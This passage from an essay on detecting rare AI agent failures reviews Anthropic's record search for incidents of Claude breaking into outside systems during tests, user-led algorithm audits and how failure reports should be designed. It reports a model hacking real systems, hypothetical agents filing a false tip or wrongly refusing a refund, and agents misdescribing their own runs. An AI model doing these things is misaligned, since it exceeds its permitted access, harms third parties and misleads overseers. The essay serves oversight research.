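Some failures are too rare for any realistic group of users to find by checking their own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. The company collected about 481 million records of runs. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

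Four incidents in 481 million records don't give a meaningful failure rate, because all four happened in tests from one outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the model to the internet. No group of people could have read all those records, but machine searches can miss incidents too. An earlier search of about 141,000 records missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. A search for break-ins may also miss something like a false tip on a web form, which doesn't require a break-in.

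### What users found that experts had missed

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that users uncovered harmful behavior that expert auditors had missed in systems including search engines, rating sites and translation programs.

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatically cropped previews of tall pictures seemed to favor white faces over Black ones, and they posted test pictures to see whether it kept happening. Twitter had tested the cropping program for bias before releasing it and found none. When the company tested again, it found a modest difference in favor of white people and a larger one in favor of women, and it moved away from automatic cropping. The users had correctly identified a problem, but measuring it required a systematic test.

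*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* identifies 15 cases in which users investigated harmful algorithmic behavior, and examines four of them closely, involving image cropping and rating sites. These cases show that users can find such behavior, but not how often they miss it, because the collection leaves out harms that no user noticed.

These cases were also easier to reproduce than agent failures, because anyone could post two faces and compare the crop with other people's results. The shop owner's failure involves private orders, so another owner can't rerun it.

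*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that DeVos and colleagues used think-aloud interviews, diaries, and workshops to study how people find such harms. It also notes that the many users who join an audit may have no explicit or shared goal. Having no set goal helps them find things nobody was looking for, but it also means there is no record of what they didn't check.

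Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues (2011), in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, studied whether a small crowd of users could share the job of checking an assistant. The crowd brought benefits beyond a lighter workload for each person, but these benefits tapered off as the crowd grew. Simple probability may partly explain why. If each person independently has a 39% chance of catching a certain failure, two people have a 63% chance between them and five have a 92% chance. The second person adds 24 percentage points, while the fifth adds about five.

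In *End-User Audits* (Lam et al., 2022), a person rates a small set of online comments, and a tool estimates how she would rate a much larger set. The tool then shows her where these estimates differ from the ratings of a program that detects toxic comments. Seventeen people without technical training used the tool and found problems that experts had already reported. They also found some that had received little attention, such as veiled hate that the program missed and slurs that it flagged even though the targeted groups had reclaimed them. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites this as evidence that such people can lead investigations of a whole system if a tool helps them form hypotheses, collect evidence and present it.

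Who takes part matters as well as how many. *Whose Knowledge Counts* (2026), on designing auditing tools with teachers in Hawaiʻi, notes that companies often recruit auditors through crowdwork websites, which may not produce the best results. A crowdworker can judge whether an answer is rude, but is less likely to know that a lesson plan gets local history wrong.

### What a developer can act on

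The developer would learn almost nothing from a thumbs-down on the refused refund. As OpenAI observes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the problem. The owner might, for example, have disliked the wording of the email.

A report is useful when somebody else can reproduce the failure from it. For the coat, the report should include the owner's instruction; the order, delivery and return dates; what the agent did; and what she expected. The software should add the model version and the log of the agent's actions, since the agent's own account of a run can be wrong. *MonitrLLM* describes a system, built partly on this idea, that collects people's real conversations with language models, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked.

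Collecting this much creates a privacy problem, because the log also contains a customer's name, address and purchases. The owner should be able to send the three dates without the rest. She can do that only if she already suspects that the dates matter or the software has flagged them as possibly relevant.

Good reports can establish that a failure exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Suppose the developer gets 39 reports from 2 million runs. If users catch 39% of failures and report one in 20 of those they catch, the agent fails once in 1,000 runs. If they report only one in 200, it fails once in 100 runs. The developer could distinguish these cases by thoroughly checking a random sample of runs. A sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate were one in 1,000, and a much smaller sample would be enough if it were one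 in 100.

The people best placed to report harm may be those affected by an agent rather than its users. The refused customer has no account with the agent's developer and may not know that an agent wrote the email. The Philadelphia police did not know where their tip came from. Neither would see a reporting button inside the owner's app. The refusal email could include a notice that an AI agent made the decision and a way to dispute it with both the shop and the company that built the agent.
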